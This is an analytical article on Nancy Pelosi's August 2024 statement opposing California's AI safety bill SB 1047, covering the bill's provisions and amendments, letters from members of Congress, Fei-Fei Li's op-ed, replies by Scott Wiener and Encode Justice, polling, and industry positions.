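# Nancy Pelosi's August 2024 statement opposing California's SB 1047

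## The bill and the letters from members of Congress

On 16 August 2024 Nancy Pelosi, the San Francisco Democrat and former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of artificial intelligence. Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the state Senate, wrote the bill, titled the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The California Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, vetoed it on 29 September.

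Other members of Congress had objected before Pelosi did. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose and her party's senior member on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, criticized the bill in a statement on 13 August. Two days later, Lofgren and Khanna joined six colleagues in asking Newsom to veto it.

### What SB 1047 required

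When Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, his announcement on the California State Senate website described duties for the developers of the most powerful AI systems and none for startups with weaker ones. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version both houses passed, kept to that plan. For a model to be a "covered model", its training had to take more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million at average cloud prices.

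Fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a new use, could also make someone the developer of a covered model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties for the result, as a new covered model, only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could reset the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

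Most of the duties concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- losses on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, where a human who did the same thing would have committed a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
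- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

The bill required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm, including harm from later modifications of the model, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send one to the state attorney general.

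Before releasing a model, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would also have to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. After release, it would have to send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance from its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours. Yearly outside audits would start in 2026.

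The shutdown requirement, which critics called a "kill switch", applied to the training of a covered model and to copies and derivatives "controlled by a developer". It did not cover a copy that someone else had downloaded and was running. Companies that ran very large computing clusters also had to know their customers and be able to shut down any resources used to train an advanced model, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

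A developer was liable only if it skipped a required step or failed to take reasonable care. In judging its care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how its practice compared with that of other developers of similar models. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

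Two other parts of the bill drew little opposition. Under the first, developers could not stop employees from reporting safety concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against those who did. This protection applied even if the employer had broken no law, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second called for a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, preferably housed within the University of California. The planning would go ahead only if a later state budget funded it.

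### The amendments of 15 August

The bill reached this form late. Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company that would have had to comply with it, wrote to an Assembly member on 23 July with proposed changes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), one of them was to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused and to drop enforcement before any harm. On 15 August, as the bill cleared a key Assembly committee, Wiener accepted a number of Anthropic's proposals along with changes that other critics had sought. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill. The main ones were these:

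- Developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety.
- The penalty of perjury for false compliance certificates disappeared, and the certificates became "statements".
- The planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator, disappeared too. Its remaining tasks went to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a Board of Frontier Models that grew from five members to nine.
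- Developers would have to take "reasonable care" against critical harm, in place of giving "reasonable assurance".
- The $10 million floor for fine-tuning became permanent, beyond the power of any agency to change.
- A developer would answer only for harms that its own model had caused or materially enabled.
- Developers would record specific tests before release, not before training.
- Safety protocols and audit reports would become public, with redactions.
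- A rule requiring uniform prices from developers and cloud providers fell away.

Some of the changes addressed complaints based on a misreading of the bill. The earlier version stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out, but opponents had said that developers would need to guarantee that no use of a model could end in catastrophe. Brookings thinks this misreading probably contributed to the removal of "reasonable assurance". Other opponents still objected to the bill. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the changes were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers.

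Press accounts disagree about the enforcement change. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. A San Francisco Chronicle story, reprinted by Government Technology as *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, reported that the amendments narrowed such suits but did not eliminate them.

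The Chronicle was right. The bill's enforcement section listed several remedies separately, with different conditions. The large penalties against developers required death, bodily harm, damage to property, theft, or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", and the last of these can exist before anyone is hurt. Injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, carried no such condition. The attorney general could therefore have asked a court to stop a developer that had released a covered model without testing it, for example. The request might have failed, because Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Anthropic had got most, but not all, of what it asked for on this point.

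### Lofgren's objections and Wiener's answers

Lofgren wrote on 7 August, eight days before these changes. She was addressing the 3 July version, since LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) shows no new text until 19 August. In her letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she told Wiener that she rarely contacted the Legislature about state bills and had not expected this one to move quickly. She supported CalCompute and the whistleblower provisions but urged the Legislature to put the bill aside for further study. Wiener replied on 11 August. He disputed that the bill had moved quickly, saying that he had published an outline in September 2023 and that the bill had since passed four policy committees, a fiscal committee and a vote of the Senate.

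Lofgren's main technical complaint was that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that no standardized tests existed that would let a developer say with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm. She wrote that the bill nonetheless required firms to follow guidance that industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had not yet written. Wiener answered that NIST had just issued a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models, and that the largest developers had already promised the White House and a summit in Seoul that they would do this kind of testing. He argued that referring to outside standards would let the bill keep up with the field, and that a legislature that waited for settled standards would never act.

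Part of this dispute is about wording. The enrolled bill required developers to "consider" industry best practices and applicable NIST guidance, which is much weaker than requiring them to follow either. The rest is a matter of judgment about whether a duty of reasonable care can work while the profession is still deciding what reasonable care is. Lofgren was correct that tests for dangerous capabilities were immature in 2024, and Wiener did not really deny it.

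She also wrote that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models had led to mass casualties or weapons. Wiener rejected the word "existential". He replied that the bill dealt with engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids or banks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves named biological and chemical weapons as a potential threat from their models. He added that the legislature usually addresses one problem per bill, and listed nine other AI bills then pending on present harms such as deepfakes, election deception and automated discrimination.

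That list shows that California was not neglecting present harms, although SB 1047 itself did not address them. Specialists disagreed about how likely the larger harms were, and no statute could settle that question. On the day Lofgren wrote, four professors, including two winners of the Turing Award for computer science, sent Newsom and legislative leaders a letter supporting the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote that the risks were uncertain in nature and timing but "probable and significant enough" to make safety testing necessary. The bill's supporters wanted to act without waiting for the evidence of actual harm that Lofgren was asking for.

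Open-weight models, which most documents in the dispute call "open source", are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Lofgren argued that the bill would hold the original developer liable when somebody else misused such a model, and that developers would respond by no longer releasing them. Small companies would then lose access to models they could never afford to build. She cited a federal report from the previous month that advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for now. Wiener answered this objection in less detail than others, pointing to the $100 million threshold and to several earlier amendments he had made for the open-source community.

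The amendments of 15 August addressed her objection more fully, but she still had a case. Under the final bill, a developer was liable only if it had broken a duty and its model had caused or materially enabled the harm. The developer still had to test for what others might do by modifying the model, however, and it could not take back the weights once they were public. A cautious company could reasonably see that as a reason to keep its weights private. Neither letter offered evidence that could settle whether many companies would have done so.

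The bill's text most clearly settles the dispute over the shutdown requirement. Lofgren wrote that developers would have to be able to turn off an AI system "at any time", and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system that its developer could shut down. Wiener replied that the duty ended once the model left the developer's possession, for example after an open release. The definition of "full shutdown" in the bill that the California Legislature passed includes the same limit. Wiener was describing the bill as it stood before the August amendments, so the limit was not a concession to Lofgren. Her worry could apply only to businesses that use a model on its developer's own servers, which the developer can already switch off.

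Lofgren saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. She cited Facebook's owner, Meta, which had recently withheld its newest multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) from Europe because of the rules there. Wiener said similar forecasts about the state's data privacy law had not come true. He added that the bill's duties came from doing business in California, so a company could avoid them only by giving up business in the world's fifth-largest economy.

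His second argument addresses only relocation. The bill did not exempt developers headquartered in other states, so a company would have gained nothing by moving its head office. The argument does not address the Meta example, in which a company stayed where it was and withheld a product from a market larger than California. Bengio and his co-signatories thought it "absurd" to expect large companies to withdraw from the state altogether, but Lofgren had also raised the possibility that companies would hold back only particular models.

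The last point in the exchange was whether California should leave AI to Congress. Lofgren had not asked it to, though she had mentioned that her committee had jurisdiction over AI and had helped write one of the first federal AI laws. Wiener replied that, apart from the law on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation since the days of the floppy disk, and that California had filled the gap on privacy, social media and net neutrality. Lofgren did make the federal argument later, in a letter of 19 August with Anna Eshoo, another Silicon Valley Democrat, and again in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), where she said that the issue "should be handled at the federal level".

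There was little legal dispute over Congress's power to override state law on a subject, which lawyers call federal preemption. SB 1047 itself stated that it would not apply where federal law preempted it. Scott Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, reports that Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that displaced his own. He and the bill's critics in Congress disagreed about how soon Congress would write one.

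### Khanna's statement and the letter to Newsom

Khanna's statement of 13 August was milder. In the text that Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* reproduced, he agreed "wholeheartedly" that AI needed legislation and said he appreciated the intention behind SB 1047, but he feared that the bill would be ineffective, punish individual entrepreneurs and small businesses, and hurt California's spirit of innovation. He wanted lawmakers to start with clear labels on AI-generated products, then pass stronger privacy rules, and then antitrust measures so that the public would not depend on one or two platforms.

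Khanna's remark about small businesses is hard to reconcile with a bill whose coverage started at $100 million in training costs. It makes sense only if he meant indirect effects on small firms that build on other companies' models, as Lofgren had argued, but he did not say so.

On 15 August he and Lofgren signed a joint letter to Newsom with Anna Eshoo of Menlo Park, Scott Peters of San Diego, Tony Cárdenas of Pacoima, Ami Bera of Elk Grove, Nanette Barragán of San Pedro and Lou Correa of Santa Ana. All eight were Democrats, and five came from outside Silicon Valley. They conceded that it was "somewhat unusual" for sitting members of Congress to give their views on state legislation, but asked the governor to veto the bill if it reached him.

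Much of the letter repeated Lofgren's. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes two of the repeated points, that the methods for understanding AI risk were in their infancy and that the bill neglected misinformation and deepfakes in favor of extreme scenarios. The letter also reused her sentence about companies leaving California, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) shows. The eight summed up the bill as "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". Like Lofgren, they had some praise for the bill. They supported CalCompute, as Sunny Gandhi noted in *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the bill's co-sponsor Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group.

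The letter did add some arguments, including one about the people who use AI models. The signatories considered it unreasonable to expect developers to control completely what users do, and thought developers could hardly certify certain outcomes without intruding on users' rights, including privacy. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, soon quoted this passage in its own request for a veto, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). The point about privacy is serious, because a company that must watch for misuse has a reason to watch its customers. The point about complete control is weaker, at least against the final text, which required developers to take reasonable care.

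In a later letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) restated two more of the eight members' arguments. The first was that the bill would push developers of highly capable models toward closed development. The second was that the way to prevent AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction was through federal rules on the physical tools needed to make them. This second argument went further than Lofgren's first letter, which had mostly asked for delay, because it offered an alternative to the bill. Controls on laboratory equipment might stop someone with a recipe for a pathogen, but they would do nothing about a cyberattack on a power grid, which was also among the bill's critical harms.

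The committee adopted the amendments later on the same day that the eight members sent their letter, so the members were asking Newsom to veto a version that was about to be replaced. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged that the changes had improved the bill, but they still opposed it.

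## Pelosi's statement and the replies to it

On 16 August, the day after the eight members wrote to Newsom, Pelosi also opposed the bill in a short press release, *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (Pelosi, 2024). She wrote it as Speaker Emerita, an honorary title, and had no formal say over a state bill.

### The statement of 16 August

Pelosi opened her press release with the federal government's work on AI, which she wrote had been "a central policy focus" of the president and Congress for the past few years. She said Joe Biden had taken the lead by meeting intellectual, business and community leaders, and that both chambers of Congress had heard early on from academics, entrepreneurs and others. Their review now centered on "if and what standards and guardrails should Congress legislate". She wrote that members wanted to improve AI as well as guard against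 it, and were continuing this work in the House's Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. Its co-chairs were two Californians, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte.

This opening implied that Congress was already dealing with the subject, but Pelosi did not say that California should wait. That would have been hard to argue, since she had conceded, with the word "if", that Congress had not yet decided whether to set standards at all. She had also welcomed state technology law before. In September 2018 she appeared with Wiener in San Francisco to support his bill on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill* (Pelosi, 2018), she praised him for taking up "this big cause for the American people". In both cases no federal rule was in force, though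 in 2018 California could copy one that had recently been repealed.

Pelosi wrote that "the view of many of us in Congress" was that SB 1047 was "well-intentioned but ill informed". She linked to Lofgren's letter to Wiener and to the letter in which Eshoo, Khanna and other members opposed the bill. She wanted California to lead in a way that protected "consumers, data, intellectual property and more", and judged SB 1047 "more harmful than helpful in that pursuit".

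The bill mainly dealt with weapons, attacks on infrastructure and other very large-scale damage, none of which Pelosi mentioned. Someone could agree with her that the bill would do nothing for intellectual property and still support it as a way to protect the power grid.

Pelosi referred readers to Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li for "a better path", calling her "California's top AI academic and researcher". In extracts published by The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, Pelosi said Li had warned that the bill would have significant unintended consequences, stifle innovation and harm the American AI ecosystem. Pelosi also said Li had urged Biden to adopt a "moonshot mentality" to spur AI education, research and partnership.

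Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) quotes the last part of the statement. Pelosi wrote that California had people who understood the technology, that the legislature had many AI proposals besides SB 1047, and that "reviewing them all" would show the best way forward. Wiener had told Lofgren in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the session had begun with more than 50 AI bills and that about 30 were still under consideration. Pelosi did not say which of them she preferred, and the session had only two weeks left.

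She ended by hoping that California's laws would be a model for the nation and the world, and would enable "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate". SB 1047 seems at first to fit this hope quite well, because its duties fell on the developers with the most money to spend and it proposed CalCompute for researchers and startups. Pelosi did not mention CalCompute, which Lofgren and the eight members had praised.

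Pelosi did not explain why her wish was a reason to oppose the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo gave an explanation three days later, when they wrote that openness promotes competition because it gives small firms access to markets. Their argument depends on Lofgren's earlier prediction that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models.

Pelosi's own arguments were about what AI policy should achieve and who should benefit from it. She relied on Lofgren, the eight members and Li for her claim that SB 1047 would do harm. She did not name any provision of the bill or mention the previous day's amendments, and all three documents she linked to criticized the version that those amendments replaced. She could hardly have studied the amended text, which did not appear until 19 August, but she could have acknowledged that the bill was changing, as Lofgren and Eshoo did in their letter.

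### Fei-Fei Li's op-ed

Pelosi offered no technical criticism herself, so much of her case depended on the article she recommended, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, which Fortune had published on 6 August. In it, Li (2024) argued that SB 1047 would do the most damage to those already at a disadvantage to the technology giants: the public sector, universities and "little tech". Li codirected Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and had founded an AI startup. Pelosi described her as "widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI'", which matches Fortune's author note word for word.

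Li first objected that if somebody misused a model, the bill would hold both that person and the model's original developer liable. She argued that developers, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", could not predict every possible use of their models, so the bill would make them "pull back and act defensively".

The final text gives this only limited support, because a developer was liable only if it had broken a duty of its own, and budding coders fell far below the spending thresholds. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who answered Li point by point in an open letter, added that the bill required reasonable safeguards against a short list of severe harms, not a prediction of every use.

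Li's description fits modified models better. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model took over responsibility for it. Below that amount, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that the modified model would not enable a critical harm. Most people can afford cheap modifications, which are probably also the hardest to foresee, so the original developer still had a real burden, though a much narrower one than Li described.

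Li's second objection was that the bill would "shackle open-source development". She wrote that every model over the threshold would need a "kill switch", and that programmers would hesitate to build on downloaded programs that might be deleted. This is wrong, because the shutdown requirement did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. Wiener had explained this to Lofgren five days before Pelosi recommended the op-ed. The journalist Garrison Lovely also calls Li's claim false in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, and notes that both Pelosi and the eight members cited her prominently.

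Like Li, an expert named Tiell found the shutdown language troubling. He told GZERO Media that he liked the bill's restriction to the largest models but thought its wording seemed to assume that developers could control versions derived from their models. He warned that this could hurt the commercial prospects of such models across much of the industry. The bill's definition covered only derivatives that the developer controlled, which also resolves most of this concern.

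Li predicted "a death knell" for academic research. She argued in part that students learn by studying open-weight models and would lose access to them. She was wrong to blame the shutdown requirement, for the reason just given, but the fear that liability would discourage companies from releasing such models does not depend on that mistake. Wiener thought the bill addressed the concern. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), he cited the $10 million threshold and the amendments that limited key requirements to models under the developer's control.

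Li also argued that the bill might one day regulate universities directly. She conceded that academic models were then below the threshold, but argued that they would exceed it if the government put much more money into public research. That was possible, but only if a university spent more than $100 million on training a single model. Li wanted the state to be "doubling down on public-sector AI investment", but her article did not mention CalCompute, the bill's own proposal for doing so.

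She also called the bill's threshold arbitrary and described it as a certain amount of computing power "or" a cost of $100 million. The final bill required both, so it covered fewer models than her wording suggests. Like Lofgren, she complained that the bill did not address bias and deepfakes.

Li said she was not against regulating AI and offered to work with Wiener on a better law. Her article fairly states what many academics feared, but on the main points that can be checked against the bill's text, she was wrong or left out an important limit.

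Pelosi could have found an equally eminent supporter of the bill in the same magazine. On 15 August, Fortune published Yoshua Bengio's *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers* (2024), which called SB 1047 "a positive and reasonable step" and "technically sound legislation". Bengio was one of the four professors who had written to Newsom the week before. Pelosi did not mention in her statement that leading researchers disagreed about the bill.

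### Wiener's reply

Wiener replied at once that he had "enormous respect" for Pelosi, but added, "I respectfully and strongly disagree with her statement," according to TechCrunch's *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as ‘ill-informed’*. He called the bill a "straight-forward, common-sense, light-touch" measure in line with Biden's executive order on AI. Pelosi had opened her statement by citing Biden's leadership, so both were claiming the president's support for their approach.

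He mainly argued in his statement that the bill applied only to the largest AI developers and asked them only to do the basic safety testing that each had repeatedly promised. He complained that some people were now claiming those tests would harm innovation, and he rejected the idea that innovation required the public to leave safety to technology companies and venture capitalists. The following week he repeated to KQED that the bill was "simply requiring" what the labs had publicly committed to.

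The companies had in fact made these promises, including the commitments to the White House and at the Seoul summit that Wiener had cited in his letter to Lofgren. He had told her that he did not think them sufficient, because the public should not have to rely on "voluntary, unenforceable industry commitments". He had also pointed out that the bill was milder than the licensing of AI models, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended to the US Senate in 2023.

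But SB 1047 went further than the companies' promises. A company that makes a voluntary commitment can largely decide what counts as adequate testing, and faces no fine if it does too little. The bill added outside audits, incident reports and penalties, and a company could sincerely intend to test its models and still object to all of these. Wiener's "only" made the bill sound smaller than it was. It was an odd word to emphasize so heavily, because the enforceable parts were the best reason for having a law.

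His point about the largest developers addressed Pelosi's hope that big technology companies would not dominate, but not the worry about small firms that depend on large companies' open-weight models.

### Encode Justice's open letter

A few days later, Gandhi replied for Encode Justice in an open letter to Pelosi and the eight members. He was much less deferential than Wiener. He found it "frankly surprising" that members of Congress, who had made no progress on federal AI rules, should try to obstruct a state that was making progress. He wrote that their arguments echoed the talking points of companies that resist regulation. If they objected to state action, he argued, they should write a federal law on the same risks and override California's.

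Encode Justice is a youth organization, and Gandhi wrote that young activists had warned about social media for years. He said Congress had done little while misinformation spread and young people's mental health suffered. This time, young activists wanted lawmakers to act before the harm occurred. He asked the members to withdraw their opposition if the bill passed the Assembly.

Much of the letter repeated answers that Wiener had already given, but Gandhi added some evidence. He responded to the complaint that the risks were hypothetical by saying that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons, and that researchers had turned GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, into a system with rudimentary web-hacking skills. The second example was a long way from an attack on critical infrastructure, but Gandhi argued that such abilities would grow as models improved.

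He answered the warning that companies would leave by quoting AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies regional economies. She thought Silicon Valley was not going away "because of reasonable regulation that carries a small burden of compliance". Her expertise gives her view some weight, but she assumed the burden would be small, which the bill's opponents denied.

Gandhi made two errors while correcting others. He wrote that the members were wrong about federal testing guidance, partly because NIST had released it in July. Wiener had more accurately told Lofgren that the guidance was still a draft. Gandhi also wrote that the bill "creates" CalCompute, but it only provided for planning it.

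He addressed Pelosi first and said that her statement repeated many of the eight members' points. But all of his specific corrections were to their letter, which she had not signed. She had made no claims about testing, fine-tuning or the shutdown requirement for him to correct.

### The polls

Finally, Gandhi argued that the public disagreed with Pelosi and her colleagues. He cited a poll, without naming the pollster, in which 77 percent of likely California voters supported SB 1047. He told the members that their opposition was in "stark contrast to what your constituents actually want".

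Voters' support for the bill depended heavily on how pollsters described it. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for rules against catastrophic AI risks, polled voters on it several times. In July, the question in AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described safety tests, and liability for companies that caused catastrophes without taking appropriate precautions. It then gave arguments from both sides, including the concern that such laws would most harm small and open-source developers. AIPI's *New Poll* reports that people who worked in technology were slightly more favorable than other voters, with 64 percent for the bill and 17 percent against. After Anthropic asked for changes, AIPI's *Poll* found that most voters wanted the bill as it was.

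Opponents got a very different result. Respondents to the poll in the *August 2024 Statewide Survey Polling Memo SB 1047* (2024) read that "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" might drive companies, investment and jobs out of California before answering whether they supported a proposal like SB 1047, "given everything you just read". Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account sympathetic to the bill's supporters, calls this poll biased, and the wording supports that.

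Critics had also complained about the supporters' polls, so AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the answers of 1,018 likely California voters surveyed on 13 and 14 September. The main question listed the bill's requirements, the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue. It then contrasted the danger to open-source AI and competition with the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

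| Poll of California voters | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, after Anthropic's proposals | 65% | 25% |
| Opponents' poll, August | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, wording agreed with Ball, September | 62% | 25% |

The jointly worded poll is the best of these measures of opinion. It supports Gandhi's claim that most voters favored the bill, but the majority was 15 points smaller than the one he cited. Different dates and samples may explain part of that gap. Supporters kept publishing higher figures. Economic Security California Action, another co-sponsor, released a national YouGov poll from the same week in September that showed 80 percent support.

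Even the joint result calls for some caution. Support ranged from 28 to 77 percent within a few months, so many respondents probably had no firm opinion before the pollster described the bill to them. The polls also covered the whole state and did not separately measure the views of Pelosi's constituents in San Francisco, although 68 percent of Democrats in the joint poll supported the bill.

Colson and Ball also tested how voters reacted to the people on each side, naming Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, among the critics, and Bengio, Elon Musk and the Los Angeles Times among the supporters. Voters sided with the supporters by 48 percent to 33. Among Democrats the split was 50 to 32, so naming Pelosi did not win over most voters in her own party.

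The two camps' polls again differed on whether the state or Congress should act. In the opponents' survey, 51 percent thought AI policy was best handled at the federal level and 25 percent at the state level. In the joint poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34 percent wanted only the federal government to regulate. These answers are compatible, because a voter may prefer a national law and still want a state law when there is no national one, as Wiener did.

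### Pelosi on KQED

Pelosi discussed the bill again on KQED's radio program *Forum* on 29 August, the day after the Assembly passed it. She said that California was the birthplace of AI and had the knowledge and the entrepreneurship, so it had a responsibility "to do the right thing". She said SB 1047 did "not do the job" and again called it well-intentioned but ill-informed. She did not want the state "going down a bad path on something this serious", and she denied that her opposition had anything to do with elections.

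Her emphasis had changed a little since 16 August, from saying the bill would do more harm than good to saying it would not work. The two complaints are compatible but need different evidence, and she gave none for either in the remarks KQED reported. By then the amended text had been public for ten days and Wiener and Gandhi had both replied to her, but she still did not name a provision she wanted the legislature to change.

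## Industry opposition and the explanations for Pelosi's intervention

When Pelosi published her statement on 16 August 2024, several of the largest AI companies and some of Silicon Valley's best-known investors had already publicly opposed SB 1047. The best-known support from within the industry came later.

### Who stood where

| Company or person | Position on SB 1047 | When |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | June 2024 |
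| Meta | Against | June |
| Y Combinator | Against | By 1 July |
| Anthropic | For, if amended | 23 July |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | For | 7 August |
| Google | Against | By 12 August |
| OpenAI | Against | 14 August |
| Nancy Pelosi | Against | 16 August |
| Anthropic | Qualified support | Later in August |
| Elon Musk | For | 26 August |

Trade groups for the largest technology companies had opposed the bill since February, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Startups and their investors became vocal around June. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) objected most to liability. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) told the firm's readers that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models.

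Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups, organized a letter signed by more than 130 founders warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that the letter also said developers could be jailed for failing to anticipate misuse. That fear came from the bill's perjury penalty for lying to the state, which Wiener dropped in August. He had already replied to Y Combinator and a16z on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). On 2 August a16z (2024) wrote back that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in technology.

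Google claimed that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. OpenAI took no public position until two days before Pelosi's statement. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that OpenAI had told Wiener that serious AI risks were a national security matter for the federal government to handle. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was neutral but also preferred a national law.

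Anthropic belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. After Wiener made many of the changes Anthropic had requested in July, the company wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to Pluribus News. Musk said the bill was "a tough call" but that California should "probably" pass it, KQED reported.

Researchers were divided too. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked the bill in June. Andrew Ng, who cofounded the Google Brain research group, did the same in July during a surprise appearance at a Y Combinator event. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) describes that event and names Ron Conway among the wealthy investors who fought the bill. Conway, a longtime figure in San Francisco politics, had supported both Newsom and Wiener. Politico does not say when he first opposed the bill.

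### Big tech, startups and open-weight models

Pelosi wanted small entrepreneurs and academics to dominate AI, "not big tech". Yet Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and none of the largest technology companies had endorsed it. This was awkward for her but does not prove her wrong, since a rule that large companies oppose because of its cost to them may still hurt smaller firms in some other way. The companies' opposition is stronger evidence against a different complaint, that the bill was a scheme by big AI companies to shut out competitors. Astral Codex Ten notes that three of the companies accused of this were trying to stop the bill.

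Opponents argued that the bill would hurt startups. LeCun said that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." According to The Markup, few small companies would ever train a covered model, but many build products on models that larger companies give away. People had downloaded Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, more than 300 million times. Meta, like Lofgren, argued that fear of liability would end such releases.

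Startups did depend on open-weight models, but a startup that builds on Llama escapes one large supplier by relying on another, Meta, which can stop releasing models at any time. Open-weight models therefore did more to help small entrepreneurs than to keep big tech from dominating, and Pelosi hoped for both. Lovely also doubts a16z's claim to speak for "little tech", since the firm had invested in OpenAI and Facebook, and its cofounder Marc Andreessen sat on Facebook's board. Those ties are a reason to check the firm's argument, but they do not show that it is wrong.

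### Fei-Fei Li's startup

Li, the Stanford computer scientist whose op-ed Pelosi recommended, had a commercial tie to the same campaign through a16z, which had recently invested in World Labs, the AI startup she had founded. Lovely described World Labs as a billion-dollar company and pointed out that Fortune had not mentioned the investment when it published Li's article. In a later article, Lovely criticized Pelosi and the eight members of Congress who cited Li for the same omission.

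Li faced a related charge after the veto, when Newsom put her on a group to advise him on AI safeguards and the bill's supporters objected. She told Politico it would be "ironic" to design safeguards without the experts building AI. If having a startup or a university post was a conflict of interest, she said, so was the position of the large technology companies, which had "the biggest seat at the table".

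This is a fair defense of her place in the group, but it does not justify leaving readers of the op-ed unaware of who had funded her company. The investment does not prove that she wrote the op-ed to please a16z. According to Fortune (2024), she also signed a proposal for science-based AI policy written by Dawn Song of Berkeley and others, so her caution about regulation extended beyond this bill. Pelosi had presented her as an academic authority, and no public evidence shows whether Pelosi knew about the investment.

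### Conviction about innovation and federal primacy

Observers have attributed Pelosi's intervention to her convictions, her donors and constituents, her household's shares, and the contest for her seat. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

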